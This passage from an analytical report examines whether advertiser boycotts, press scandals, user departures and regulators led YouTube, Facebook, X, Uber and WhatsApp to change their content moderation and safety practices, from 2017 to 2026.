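Small creators also found it harder to correct mistakes. If YouTube's software wrongly judged a video unsuitable, a person would review the decision only if the channel had more than 10,000 subscribers or the video had at least 1,000 views within a week. In her April 2019 letter, Wojcicki reported that YouTube had made this software 25% more precise since January, which suggests that it had been making many mistakes.

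Some creators made up for the loss with money from their fans. *YouTube “Adpocalypse”* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023) studied video makers on Patreon, where supporters pay creators a monthly subscription. It compared those who linked to YouTube with those who never did, from August 2017 to August 2018. After YouTube announced its stricter approach in December 2017, the first group gained about 12% more subscribers and 13% more income, relative to the second. The first group also posted more subscriber-only material.

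Andres and colleagues then used software to score the titles of these posts for toxicity, meaning abusive or hostile language. Total toxicity rose by about 9% relative to the comparison group because creators were posting more. The average post was no more toxic than before. They conclude that toxicity migrated from YouTube to Patreon, but the evidence for this is weak because they did not measure toxicity on YouTube and a title is a poor guide to a video's content.

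### Did the advertisers cause the changes?

The withdrawals were a credible threat. Large companies stopped buying ads, and Google paid refunds. Andres and colleagues describe a significant drop in advertising revenue in 2017 but give no figure, so it is hard to say how much YouTube lost.

The case that the withdrawals changed YouTube is strongest for the advertising controls of March 2017. The British advertisers' association ISBA had urged Google to review its policies and its controls over where advertisements ran. Google then apologized to advertisers and changed both. No law required it to, and nobody but advertisers had much to gain from a default setting that kept advertisements away from offensive videos. The withdrawals probably also led to the higher payment threshold of 2018, because Google announced it to advertisers as the result of "extended conversations" with them and with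 creators.

Advertisers deserve less of the credit for the removal of extremist videos. European governments were pressing platforms to take down terrorist material faster in 2017, and in June Germany passed a law allowing fines for large social networks that failed to remove clearly illegal posts. That month YouTube began using machine learning to find violent extremist videos. By December it had removed more than 150,000 of them, and Wojcicki reported that it was taking down nearly 70% of such material within eight hours of upload. Governments had been asking for faster removal, while advertisers cared mainly about whether their own advertisements had appeared on such videos.

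The larger workforce also had mixed causes. Wojcicki said it extended the work on extremism to child safety and other problems, but she announced it just after the second withdrawal. Either those problems or the withdrawal might have been enough to prompt the expansion.

The evidence from 2019 cannot separate the advertisers' influence on YouTube from that of the press. YouTube closed the comments eight days after *Wired* published its findings, and the brands withdrew in that time. AT&T had set a condition, though without a deadline. But a report about predators watching children would have put any company under pressure to act, and YouTube said publicly that it was acting to keep young people safe.

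A study of Reddit, which also relies on advertising, suggests that press coverage influences moderation. In *Reddit and the Fourth Estate*, Habib and Nithyanand (2021) matched each of 120 communities that Reddit had banned or restricted for hateful content with one that was about as toxic but that Reddit had left alone. The banned or restricted communities scored nearly three times as high on a measure of negative news coverage, yet only 43 of them had received any coverage before Reddit acted. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that platforms fear bad press because it drives advertisers away, but they did not measure what advertisers did.

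YouTube's February 2019 closure of comments on videos featuring children is separate from a later restriction that resulted from American privacy enforcement. In September 2019 YouTube announced a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and the New York Attorney General over children's privacy. Google paid $170 million, and YouTube ended personalized advertising, comments and notifications on videos made for children. A nursery-rhyme cartoon that features no children has its comments off because of privacy law, whereas a parent's clip of a daughter's gymnastics class falls under the February closure and may not count as made for children.

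### Did children become safer?

The changes made after the second wave did not solve the problem. From November 2017, YouTube's policy was to turn off comments on any video of a child where predatory comments appeared. Fifteen months later, *Wired* still found such comments, some on videos with tens of millions of views. The policy was too weak because it relied on finding each bad comment, and YouTube replaced it with a general closure of comments only after a third wave.

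Closing the comments almost certainly reduced one kind of harm, since people could no longer use them to post sexual remarks or share timestamps. It did not stop the same people from watching the videos. YouTube removed more than 800,000 videos for breaking its child safety rules in the first quarter of 2019, most of them before they had ten views, but these counts don't measure how much safer children became.

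### What remains in 2026

The payment threshold of 2018 has lasted more than eight years. According to Social Media Today, a channel still needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing a year to earn a share of advertising revenue, although it can now qualify with 10 million short-video views instead of the hours. From 1 February 2027, YouTube will double the viewing requirements for new creators to 8,000 hours or 20 million short-video views.

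YouTube attributes this increase to its own growth. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s creator partner rules favor scale as Shorts payouts get stricter* connects it with a wider effort to improve content quality, which included removing 16 large channels of low-effort AI-generated videos. Neither mentions a boycott. YouTube evidently has its own commercial reasons to restrict payments, which may explain why it kept the threshold after the pressure that led to it had ended.

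However, the threshold no longer protects advertisers as fully as it did. Before late 2020, a channel that fell short of it carried no advertisements. Since then, as Abou El-Komboz and colleagues note, YouTube has been able to run advertisements on videos outside the Partner Program, though the creators receive nothing. The protection that advertisers won in 2018 therefore lasted just over two and a half years in its original form.

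YouTube has also created a lower tier for earning money from fans. A channel can sell memberships once it has 500 subscribers, three recent uploads and 3,000 hours of viewing a year, according to YouTube's help pages. This restores some income to small creators without putting advertisements beside their videos.

The restrictions on comments partly remain in place. YouTube still reserves the right to turn off comments on "some content" to protect minors, whereas in 2019 it turned them off on most videos featuring minors. It still bans comments on all videos made for children, and attributes this ban to privacy law in *Watching "made for kids" content*.

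YouTube has loosened a separate rule that hid all comments from children whose parents supervise their accounts. In April 2024, it began letting parents in two of the three supervised settings allow their children to read comments but not post them, according to Tubefilter (2024). These children get stricter filters, and YouTube removes comments that link to other websites, according to YouTube's *Video comments for supervised kid accounts*.

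## What did the advertiser boycotts of Facebook and X achieve?

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at its handling of hate speech. Facebook probably lost less than 1% of that month's revenue, but it tightened several rules during and after the boycott. Advertisers withdrew far more money from Twitter, now called X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, but achieved far less. X sued them, and the US government has since restricted how the largest advertising agencies may work together.

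### Stop Hate for Profit

The Facebook boycott, called Stop Hate for Profit, began a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Its organisers included the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, both civil rights groups, and Sleeping Giants, an online group known for persuading advertisers to leave the far-right site Breitbart. According to Hill, they chose Facebook partly because it had treated President Trump's inflammatory posts more leniently than other platforms had.

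The organisers asked companies to stop buying advertisements on Facebook during July. They demanded that Facebook appoint a senior executive with civil rights expertise, undergo regular independent audits, and refund advertisers whose advertisements had run beside content it later removed. They also wanted it to take down groups devoted to hate, end its special treatment of politicians, and let people facing severe harassment reach an employee.

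Some companies joined because their staff were pressing them to act, especially if they had been slow to respond to the protests in May. One participant told Hill that the press soon went from praising the companies to looking for gaps in their boycotts, such as Facebook-linked advertising tools they still used.

More than 1,000 of Facebook's more than 9 million advertisers publicly joined the July 2020 boycott. *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020) reports spending estimates from Pathmatics, an advertising analytics firm. The 100 largest advertisers spent $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, 12% less than the $251.4 million that the top 100 had spent a year earlier. Nine of the 100 had formally announced a pullback, and their cut from $26.2 million to $507,500 seems to account for most of the fall.

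Facebook's revenue did not dip that quarter. It was more than $21 billion, or about $7 billion a month, so the $30 million shortfall among the top 100 advertisers was about 0.4% of a month's revenue. That figure is only a rough guide to what the boycott cost Facebook, because it leaves out smaller companies and the pandemic may have caused part of the shortfall.

A much larger estimate also circulated, that advertising by 200 major participants was worth about $7 billion to Facebook. It is hard to reconcile with the Pathmatics estimates, which imply that the entire top 100 spent only about $3 billion a year.

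### Why Facebook could absorb the loss

Facebook sells advertising space by auction. When Unilever stops bidding, a smaller company wins the space, usually for less. Facebook loses only the difference between the two bids, which is often small because there are millions of other bidders. The boycotters also made advertising cheaper for everyone who stayed, including their own competitors.

Small advertisers had little reason to join the boycott. A multinational can move its budget to television for a month and earn some goodwill by announcing it, but an online shop that finds most of its customers through Facebook would lose sales, and few people would notice. Some large companies also stayed out, including Procter & Gamble, whose year-long boycott of YouTube had helped to change that site.

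Big brands have more power over older media than over online platforms. A representative of an international advertising association told Hill that its members made up a smaller share of the advertisers on Facebook and YouTube than on television channels. If the nine companies in the Pathmatics data had supplied a tenth of a television network's revenue, its managers would have found it hard to simply wait for them to return.

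Facebook's other protection was its controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg. Most of his shares carried ten votes each, so he held more than half of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company. At an ordinary company, a boycott can alarm investors, who then replace the managers or press them to settle. Facebook's other investors could not overrule Zuckerberg. He said that Facebook would not change its policies over "a threat to a small percent of our revenue" and predicted that the advertisers would be "back soon enough".

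### What Facebook conceded

Despite Zuckerberg's statement, Facebook met some of the demands at least in part:

| Demand | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Appoint a senior civil rights executive | Created the position |
| Submit to regular independent audits | Promised an independent audit |
| Remove groups devoted to hate and violent conspiracies | Banned the network of the armed Boogaloo movement, and in August suspended thousands of other groups, pages and accounts |
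| Remove groups devoted to Holocaust denial | Banned all Holocaust denial in October 2020 |
| End special treatment of politicians | Began labelling some rule-breaking posts, but still exempted politicians from fact-checking |

The campaign declared victory. According to Hill, it counted the release of a critical civil rights audit among its successes, but Facebook had commissioned that audit in 2018, two years before the boycott. The successes Hill reports do not include refunds for advertisers or a direct line to staff for victims of harassment.

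The boycott's influence is easiest to see in the warning labels, which Zuckerberg announced on 26 June 2020, the same day Unilever said it would stop advertising. Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial came more than two months after the boycott. Twitter, which had not faced a boycott, adopted a similar ban the same week, which suggests a cause common to both companies, such as the approaching presidential election or public alarm about antisemitism.

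Facebook could also satisfy advertisers without meeting the campaign's demands, through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers had set up this joint body of advertisers, agencies and platforms in 2019. It grew out of the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook. Advertisers in New Zealand boycotted the platform and persuaded the federation to call on brands everywhere to hold social media companies to account. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all joined the alliance.

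GARM's members wanted to know what they were paying for and what their advertisements appeared beside. They complained that platforms could "grade" their own homework, because outsiders could not check the platforms' figures on fraud or on how many people had seen an advertisement. GARM's charter therefore called for independent verification. In September 2020 GARM published common definitions of harmful content, with a minimum standard below which no advertisement should appear and a scale of risk above it. Platforms reported to GARM each year.

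Hill finds that Facebook used GARM to defend itself against Stop Hate for Profit. Its head of marketing cited the company's commitment to GARM in messages to advertisers, and the company cited it again in its point-by-point public reply to the campaign. Facebook could therefore present itself as meeting the advertising industry's standards while refusing much of what the boycotters had asked for. Those standards were also narrower than the campaign's demands, since GARM's governing documents did not include opposition to racism, the campaign's main purpose.

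In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed part of this. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, limited its automatic searches to the most serious violations, and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill. The rules still prohibited Holocaust denial, a ban that had by then lasted more than four years.

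### The advertisers who stayed

Devaux (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, measured what happened to an American skincare brand that ignored the boycott and kept advertising on Facebook, Instagram (which Facebook owns) and Microsoft's network. Devaux used a difference-in-differences design to compare the brand's results on Facebook and Instagram with those on Microsoft's network from June 2019 to December 2020. Both sets of results had followed similar trends before the boycott.

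During the boycott, the share of ad views on Facebook and Instagram that led to a click fell by 18.8% relative to Microsoft. The price per thousand views fell by 48.6%. This is consistent with large bidders leaving the auctions, but a drop that large cannot have been typical of Facebook as a whole, or the company's revenue would have collapsed.

Devaux also reports that each click became more expensive, which does not fit the other two results. The cost of a click is the price of a view divided by the share of views that lead to a click, so those two results imply that clicks became about 37% cheaper. This inconsistency is a reason to treat the estimates with some caution.

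Devaux offers two reasons for the drop in clicks. Advertisements in the news feed, where users see one another's posts, lost more clicks than those elsewhere on the site, which suggests that hateful or divisive posts put people off the advertisements beside them. Facebook's targeting also seems to have gone wrong. The brand sold mainly to women, but the share of its advertisements that Facebook showed to men rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, then fell to 0.5% after the boycott.

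The click rate and the price recovered after 19 August, when Facebook announced that it had suspended thousands of groups, pages and accounts. A change to the rules for Facebook groups on 17 September had no effect on either. Devaux attributes the difference to the press, which covered the bans heavily and largely ignored the new rules. If that is right, a platform gains more commercially from well-publicized bans than from a little-publicized change in how it works, even if the change protects users for longer.

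Many companies had promised to stay away only for July, so their return in August may have caused the recovery instead. Devaux found that the brand's advertisements were still performing badly in the first two weeks of August, before the bans. This strengthens the case that the bans caused the recovery, although it doesn't rule out that the boycotters returned gradually.

### The exodus from X

When Musk bought Twitter and took it private, he promised to ease its restrictions on content. He cut the staff responsible for user safety, and many large brands stopped advertising. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, so the drop was probably around $2 billion a year. X later alleged in court that advertisers had withheld billions of dollars.

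A loss on that scale would have forced most companies to negotiate. Hill records that Musk instead publicly told the departing advertisers to "go fuck yourself". He could absorb the loss because he controlled a private company and had a large fortune outside it. Looser moderation was also one of his stated aims in buying Twitter, and restoring the old rules would have meant abandoning it. Models of reputation assume that owners want to maximize profit, so they are little help in predicting what an owner will do if he is willing to lose money to keep a policy.

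The Stop Hate for Profit campaign gave Facebook a list of demands, but the companies that stopped advertising on X had no common list. They left at different times, mostly to protect their own brands. X responded by giving advertisers more control over which posts their advertisements appeared beside. These controls may have helped to win back some business, but they did not remove the posts themselves.

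The clearest sign that X was restoring a safety practice came in January 2024, when it announced plans to hire 100 content moderators in Austin, Texas, to focus on child sexual exploitation. Its chief executive was due to testify to the US Senate on that subject a few days later, so pressure from legislators is a likelier explanation for the plan than lost advertising.

The five tests give different results for the two platforms:

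| Test | Facebook, 2020 | X, from late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Small, probably under 1% of a month's revenue | Large, about half of advertising revenue |
| Change | Warning labels, bans on hateful groups and on Holocaust denial | New controls for advertisers; a plan for more moderators |
| Cause | The boycott was one of several pressures | Advertisers for the controls, probably the Senate for the moderators |
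| Duration | The ban on Holocaust denial lasted; Meta relaxed other rules in 2025 | No restored protection for users to assess |
| Harm | Fell, by Facebook's own estimate | No evidence that the withdrawals reduced it |

The evidence on harm comes from Facebook's estimates of how often users see hate speech, which it began publishing in November 2020. Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, and 3 of every 10,000 a year later. These estimates are better evidence than a count of deleted posts, but Facebook both defined hate speech and measured it. The fall may also be due more to better detection software than to any rule Facebook adopted under pressure.

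Facebook changed more than X did although it lost much less, so the size of the loss cannot explain the difference. The boycott of Facebook supported demands that civil rights groups, journalists and many of the company's own employees were already making, and Facebook could meet some of those demands without giving up much. X's advertisers were asking its owner to abandon a policy he believed in.

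### The lawsuit that closed GARM

In March 2023, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, accused GARM and the World Federation of Advertisers of possibly breaking antitrust law. His committee later reported evidence that GARM and its members had "organised boycotts" of platforms and news organisations they disliked, according to AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* (2026).

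X used these accusations in August 2024 when it sued the federation and several major advertisers. It had rejoined GARM only a month earlier. The federation closed GARM within days, before any court had considered the claims.

X lost its lawsuit over the advertiser boycott on 26 March 2026. Judge Jane Boyle, of the federal court in Dallas, held that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). Antitrust law protects competition, and a company can lose customers to its rivals without competition being harmed. Boyle wrote that the only harm X alleged was that its customers "collectively chose X's competitors", in a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented the meat producer Tyson Foods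 in the case.

Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, an opinion piece hostile to X, quotes Boyle's reasoning at length. Boyle considered two ways the boycott might have harmed competition. First, a rival platform might have organised it to drive X out of the market and then raise prices. But X did not allege that any rival was behind the boycott, and it had sued Pinterest, another social media company, only as an advertiser. Second, GARM might have been a gatekeeper between X and its customers. But the advertisers themselves had organised GARM, which bought no advertising space, so if GARM turned X away, that was the same as the customers deciding not to buy.

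Boyle dismissed the case and barred X from filing it again. Another court dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble but left Rumble free to refile, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

X lost in court but still obtained the result that mattered most for future boycotts. On 29 July 2026, X and the World Federation of Advertisers announced a settlement in which the federation promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

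X continued to pursue the other defendants after the settlement. In August 2026 it asked the Fifth Circuit appeals court to revive its claims against ten advertisers, as MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026) reports. The US Department of Justice then sided with X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

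### Conspiracy or free speech?

The antitrust case against joint boycotts starts from the idea that buyers should decide separately. If all the supermarkets in a country agree not to buy from a farmer until she cuts her prices, they use their combined power to get terms that none could get alone. On this view, advertisers who jointly refuse to buy from a platform until it changes its rules do much the same.

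The law professor John Yun makes this argument in support of X in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026). He mainly objects to Boyle's view that a boycott causes antitrust injury only if it involves a competitor of the victim. Yun argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, the harm falls directly on that partner. One precedent he cites is a 1990 Supreme Court case about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants. They had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the court found this illegal.

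In *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, the American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, also criticizes Boyle's reasoning. It argues that if the boycott did unlawfully reduce competition, X's losses would follow from that, so a court should ask whether the boycott harmed competition at all. The institute takes no position on that question.

If Yun's argument succeeds, it would remove one obstacle for X, but X would still have to prove that there was an agreement. Some of X's own evidence suggests there wasn't one. In emails that X filed with its complaint, GARM's leader told an advertiser that such decisions were for each member to make at "their own discretion". Another advertiser that asked about Twitter was advised to talk to the company and decide for itself, according to Techdirt. The House committee interpreted GARM's conduct differently.

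The free-speech defence of the boycotts is that people express an opinion when they refuse to fund something or persuade others to refuse. Techdirt describes GARM's work helping advertisers make informed decisions as speech that the First Amendment protects, and blames Jordan and Musk for suppressing it. The strongest precedent is a 1982 Supreme Court decision about Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality. The court held that the Constitution protected their peaceful boycott even though the merchants lost business.

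The Mississippi residents differed from the Washington lawyers largely in seeking political rights rather than higher pay for themselves. Stop Hate for Profit resembles the Mississippi boycott, since the companies that joined it stood to gain little beyond goodwill. GARM is harder to place because it existed to protect its members' brands. Boyle's ruling described it as serving the advertisers' own economic interests, which helped them under antitrust law but would weaken a claim that they were engaged in political protest.

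### Action against Media Matters and the advertising agencies

Advertisers rarely discover for themselves what appears beside their ads, so a boycott usually depends on someone else finding out. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published an article showing major brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several large companies then stopped advertising there. X sued Media Matters in Texas within days, accusing it of manipulating the site to produce the pairings, and later brought cases in Ireland and Singapore.

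The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri also opened investigations of Media Matters, but federal courts provisionally blocked both investigations as probable retaliation for its speech, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded documents from Media Matters too. According to a 2025 order of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC wanted Media Matters' budgets, its studies of advertising on social media with the underlying data and code, and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

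A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", as Media Matters reports. The appeals court refused to lift the block that October. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which often defends conservative speakers, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Media Matters in a joint *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Media Matters at first opposed letting the FTC drop its appeal but has since called the outcome a "complete and total victory".

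The FTC had more success with the agencies. Most large companies hire an agency to buy their advertising space, and six groups dominate the business. The FTC imposed conditions on two of them, Omnicom and IPG, when it allowed them to merge in September 2025. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled immediately. Havas, the last of the six, later accepted a similar order, and the FTC reports that a court has approved it.

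The FTC's complaint concerns competition among agencies, so it avoids the problem that defeated X. The FTC argues that agencies should compete to offer each client the best brand protection at the lowest cost, and that they stopped doing so when they agreed, through GARM and another trade body, on a common minimum standard. The FTC also objects that the standard covered "misinformation", which in its view allowed rating firms to cut off money from sites with disfavoured political opinions.

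The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) shows what the agencies can no longer do. For ten years, WPP's American media-buying business may not agree with other agencies to limit business with any website, app or broadcaster because of its news or its political or social commentary. It also may not use its own lists to steer clients away from sellers of advertising space based on their political views, adherence to outside journalistic standards or commitment to diversity. A monitor will check its compliance for five years. WPP admits no wrongdoing.

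An advertiser can still leave a platform for any reason or direct WPP to follow a blacklist based on politics. But WPP may not offer that list to another client, and it must tell the FTC how often each publisher appears on such lists. An advertiser worried about hateful political content now has to write its own standards or pay somebody else to do it. A multinational can manage this, but smaller companies may not bother.

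The order does not stop WPP from screening out pornography or fraud, so it weakens some kinds of market punishment more than others. Brands can probably still react to a scandal like the one over predatory comments on YouTube much as they did in 2019. A campaign over hate speech would be harder to organise through the agencies, because hate speech is often also political commentary.

NewsGuard, which scores news sites for reliability and sells the scores to advertisers, is challenging in court an FTC investigation and the conditions on the Omnicom merger. Judges of the D.C. Circuit have questioned its lawyer about what harm these caused the firm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

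## Do users leave after a scandal, and do platforms respond?

Users rarely leave a large platform in numbers that hurt it. Facebook lost hardly any users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Twitter has lost users since 2022 but has not restored the protections they missed. Uber lost riders in 2017 and then adopted real safety measures, but it did so mostly because of regulators and lawsuits. WhatsApp came closest to giving in to users when it postponed new privacy terms in January 2021, but it did not drop them.

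### Why it is hard to leave alone

A service has network effects when its value to each user depends on how many other people use it. A messaging app that protects privacy perfectly is useless to someone whose friends have not installed it. If she leaves the app her friends do use, she loses touch with them. Each of her friends faces the same problem, so they may all stay with an app they dislike.

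Economists usually assume that people who do not use a product are unaffected by it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, drop this assumption, because a student who is not on TikTok may feel left out when everyone else is. They distinguish two measures of what a free platform is worth to its user:

value of her account = her well-being as a user − her well-being if she alone leaves

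value of the platform's existence = her well-being as a user − her well-being if nobody uses it

Suppose that, compared with a world without TikTok, a student is $20 worse off using it and would be $70 worse off if she were the only one of her friends to quit. She would pay up to $50 to keep her account, but also up to $20 to have TikTok disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Her continued use shows only that she prefers staying to quitting alone.

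### What students would pay to leave together

Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether such traps exist in experiments with American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money, until the researchers had narrowed the smallest payment the student would accept to a $20 range.

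A computer set the offer. A student selected for the study would be paid that amount to leave if it was higher than her price, and would otherwise keep her account. She had no reason to exaggerate her price, since a higher one could not raise her payment and could lose her a deal she wanted. The researchers planned to check that students had left by visiting their profiles and asking for screenshots of their app use.

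The students priced three different choices:

| Choice | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while everyone else stays | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Leave when the researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to leave too, for pay | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Have all participating students leave, including oneself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

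In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay to have everyone leave. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they still used it for fear of missing out. Students who did not use TikTok also wanted it gone, and including them raised the average payment to $43.

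The middle row of the table suggests that a walkout would be hard to organise. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave, even when the researchers were also asking their fellow students to leave. Many would apparently have liked everyone to leave but would not have followed voluntarily. A pledge to quit together is therefore likely to fail unless something holds people to it.

Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps to test whether the students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. People don't feel left out for not using map apps. The students valued the existence of these apps, so a general dislike of technology cannot explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

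The dollar amounts are less certain than the existence of the trap. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Yet 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The researchers would carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Instagram participants estimated the chance of reaching that target at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

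A follow-up experiment tested whether people value the alternatives to TikTok more when everyone has to leave it. In January 2025, just before a US law banning TikTok was due to take effect, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would value another app if the ban went ahead, and how much if they alone gave up TikTok. The share who valued Snapchat, a messaging app, more under the ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 15.5 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for YouTube and 25 for Instagram. A rival becomes more attractive when other people are moving to it, and a scandal, unlike a ban, can't guarantee that they will move.

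The same researchers also studied more than 800 University of Chicago students who jointly limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. The study had no control group, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that even if users manage to leave a platform together, they may only move to another with similar risks.

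Network effects also let companies keep users without improving the product, by making life harder for those who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out people without an iPhone.

### Uber's riders and London's regulator

A ride-hailing app is much easier to replace than a social network. Someone who deletes Uber and installs Lyft, its main American rival, does not lose touch with anyone. A larger service can attract more drivers and so offer shorter waits, but in a big city a rival's car is usually only minutes away.

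The hashtag #DeleteUber spread in late January 2017, after President Trump restricted immigration by executive order. New York taxi drivers protested by refusing trips to and from JFK airport, and Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing, the higher fares it charges at busy times. Fortune (2017) reported that many people saw this as strike-breaking. Lyft won favour by giving $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union.

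Uber lost 200,000 customers in one weekend, according to Second Measure (2017), a firm that analyses card payments. Uber's US sales had recovered by March, but its share of American ride-hailing sales fell from 83% in September 2016 to 73% a year later. The share of customers who used only Lyft rose from about 13% in December to 19%. Second Measure has since changed its data and advises against using its old posts for comparisons over time. But Edison Trends' *#DeleteUber Market Impacts* also found a swift drop in Uber receipts and a rise in Lyft's. Lyft's rides in February were up 137% on a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Lyft's user numbers soared after #DeleteUber* (2017).

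Some riders evidently left for good, but the boycott was not about their safety. Uber's concession was political too. Its founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, left Trump's business advisory council within days. The later fall in Uber's market share is harder to interpret, because the company also faced allegations of sexual harassment and stolen trade secrets that year. Kalanick resigned in June. Uber's worldwide revenue still roughly doubled in 2017.

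Uber announced the safety measures in April 2018, more than a year after #DeleteUber. It would add a button to call emergency services and make it easier for riders to share their location with friends. It would also repeat drivers' background checks every year, which it had previously done only where the law required (Segarra, 2018, *Uber Will Start Conducting More Frequent Background Checks for Drivers*). By December 2019, it had tripled its safety team to 300 people, according to ASIS International's *Uber Releases First U.S. Safety Report*.

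Riders and regulators had been asking Uber for such safety features for years, according to The Washington Post's *Uber adding safety features it resisted for years* (2018). By 2018 the legal pressure had grown. Passengers had filed lawsuits alleging sexual assault, and in 2017 Colorado fined Uber $8.9 million for letting nearly 60 people drive despite felony convictions or major traffic violations, according to KQED. The loss of riders may have contributed indirectly, by weakening Kalanick and making his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, more protective of the company's reputation. But the timing of the changes fits the legal pressure better than it fits the loss of riders.

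There is better evidence of what caused Uber's reforms in London, where the company had to explain them in court. In September 2017 Transport for London (TfL), which licenses minicab companies, refused to renew Uber's licence. TfL cited, among other reasons, how Uber reported serious crimes and how its drivers obtained medical certificates and criminal record checks. Uber could keep operating while it appealed.

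Customers backed Uber when Transport for London (TfL) refused it a licence, and its petition against the decision gathered almost a million signatures. By June 2018 the company regretted that campaign. It accepted that TfL had been right and told the court that its reforms had begun before the refusal but had since "significantly gathered momentum and speed", according to Uber's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018). It had limited drivers' hours, improved its reporting of crimes and introduced 24-hour telephone support, according to ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*.

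The court gave Uber a 15-month probationary licence, but in November 2019 TfL again refused to renew its licence. A flaw in Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on 14,788 trips. Uber then overhauled how it tested changes to its software, and in September 2020 it won an 18-month licence.

The judgment of Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) records that breaches of Uber's licence obligations fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. Uber started a programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, while it was on probation and before it was refused a licence for the second time. The chair of its London board conceded that some changes were reactions to the regulator. This concession is strong evidence because Uber was trying to show that it could be trusted, and would have looked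 better if it had acted unprompted.

Reuters' *'Unfit' Uber stripped of London license, CEO tweets 'pls work w/us'* reports that Khosrowshahi told employees "there is a high cost to a bad reputation" after London first refused Uber a licence. Given that timing, the loss in question was a licence that only the state could withhold.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that also collected information about participants' friends. The hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread within days.

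About a quarter of American users told the Pew Research Center in mid-2018 that they had deleted the Facebook app from their phones in the past year. But by Facebook's own count, its average daily users in the United States and Canada barely changed, from 184 million in December 2017 to 185 million in June 2018. People who deleted the app could still use the website, or take a break and return. In Europe the count fell from 282 million in March 2018 to 279 million in June, which Facebook attributed to the European Union's new privacy law. These counts don't measure time spent on the site, and anyone who moved to Instagram was still using a Facebook product.

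Facebook nevertheless restricted the data that outside apps could collect and cut off apps that a person had not used for three months. But it had already announced the most important safeguard in 2014, when it said it would stop apps from harvesting data about users' friends.

So few users had left that their departure can hardly explain the new restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation within days of the reports, and Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress in April. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a 20-year order that required closer oversight of outside apps. Facebook was then legally required to keep such controls, so the fact that it kept them is not evidence that users had forced a lasting change.

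### WhatsApp's postponed privacy terms

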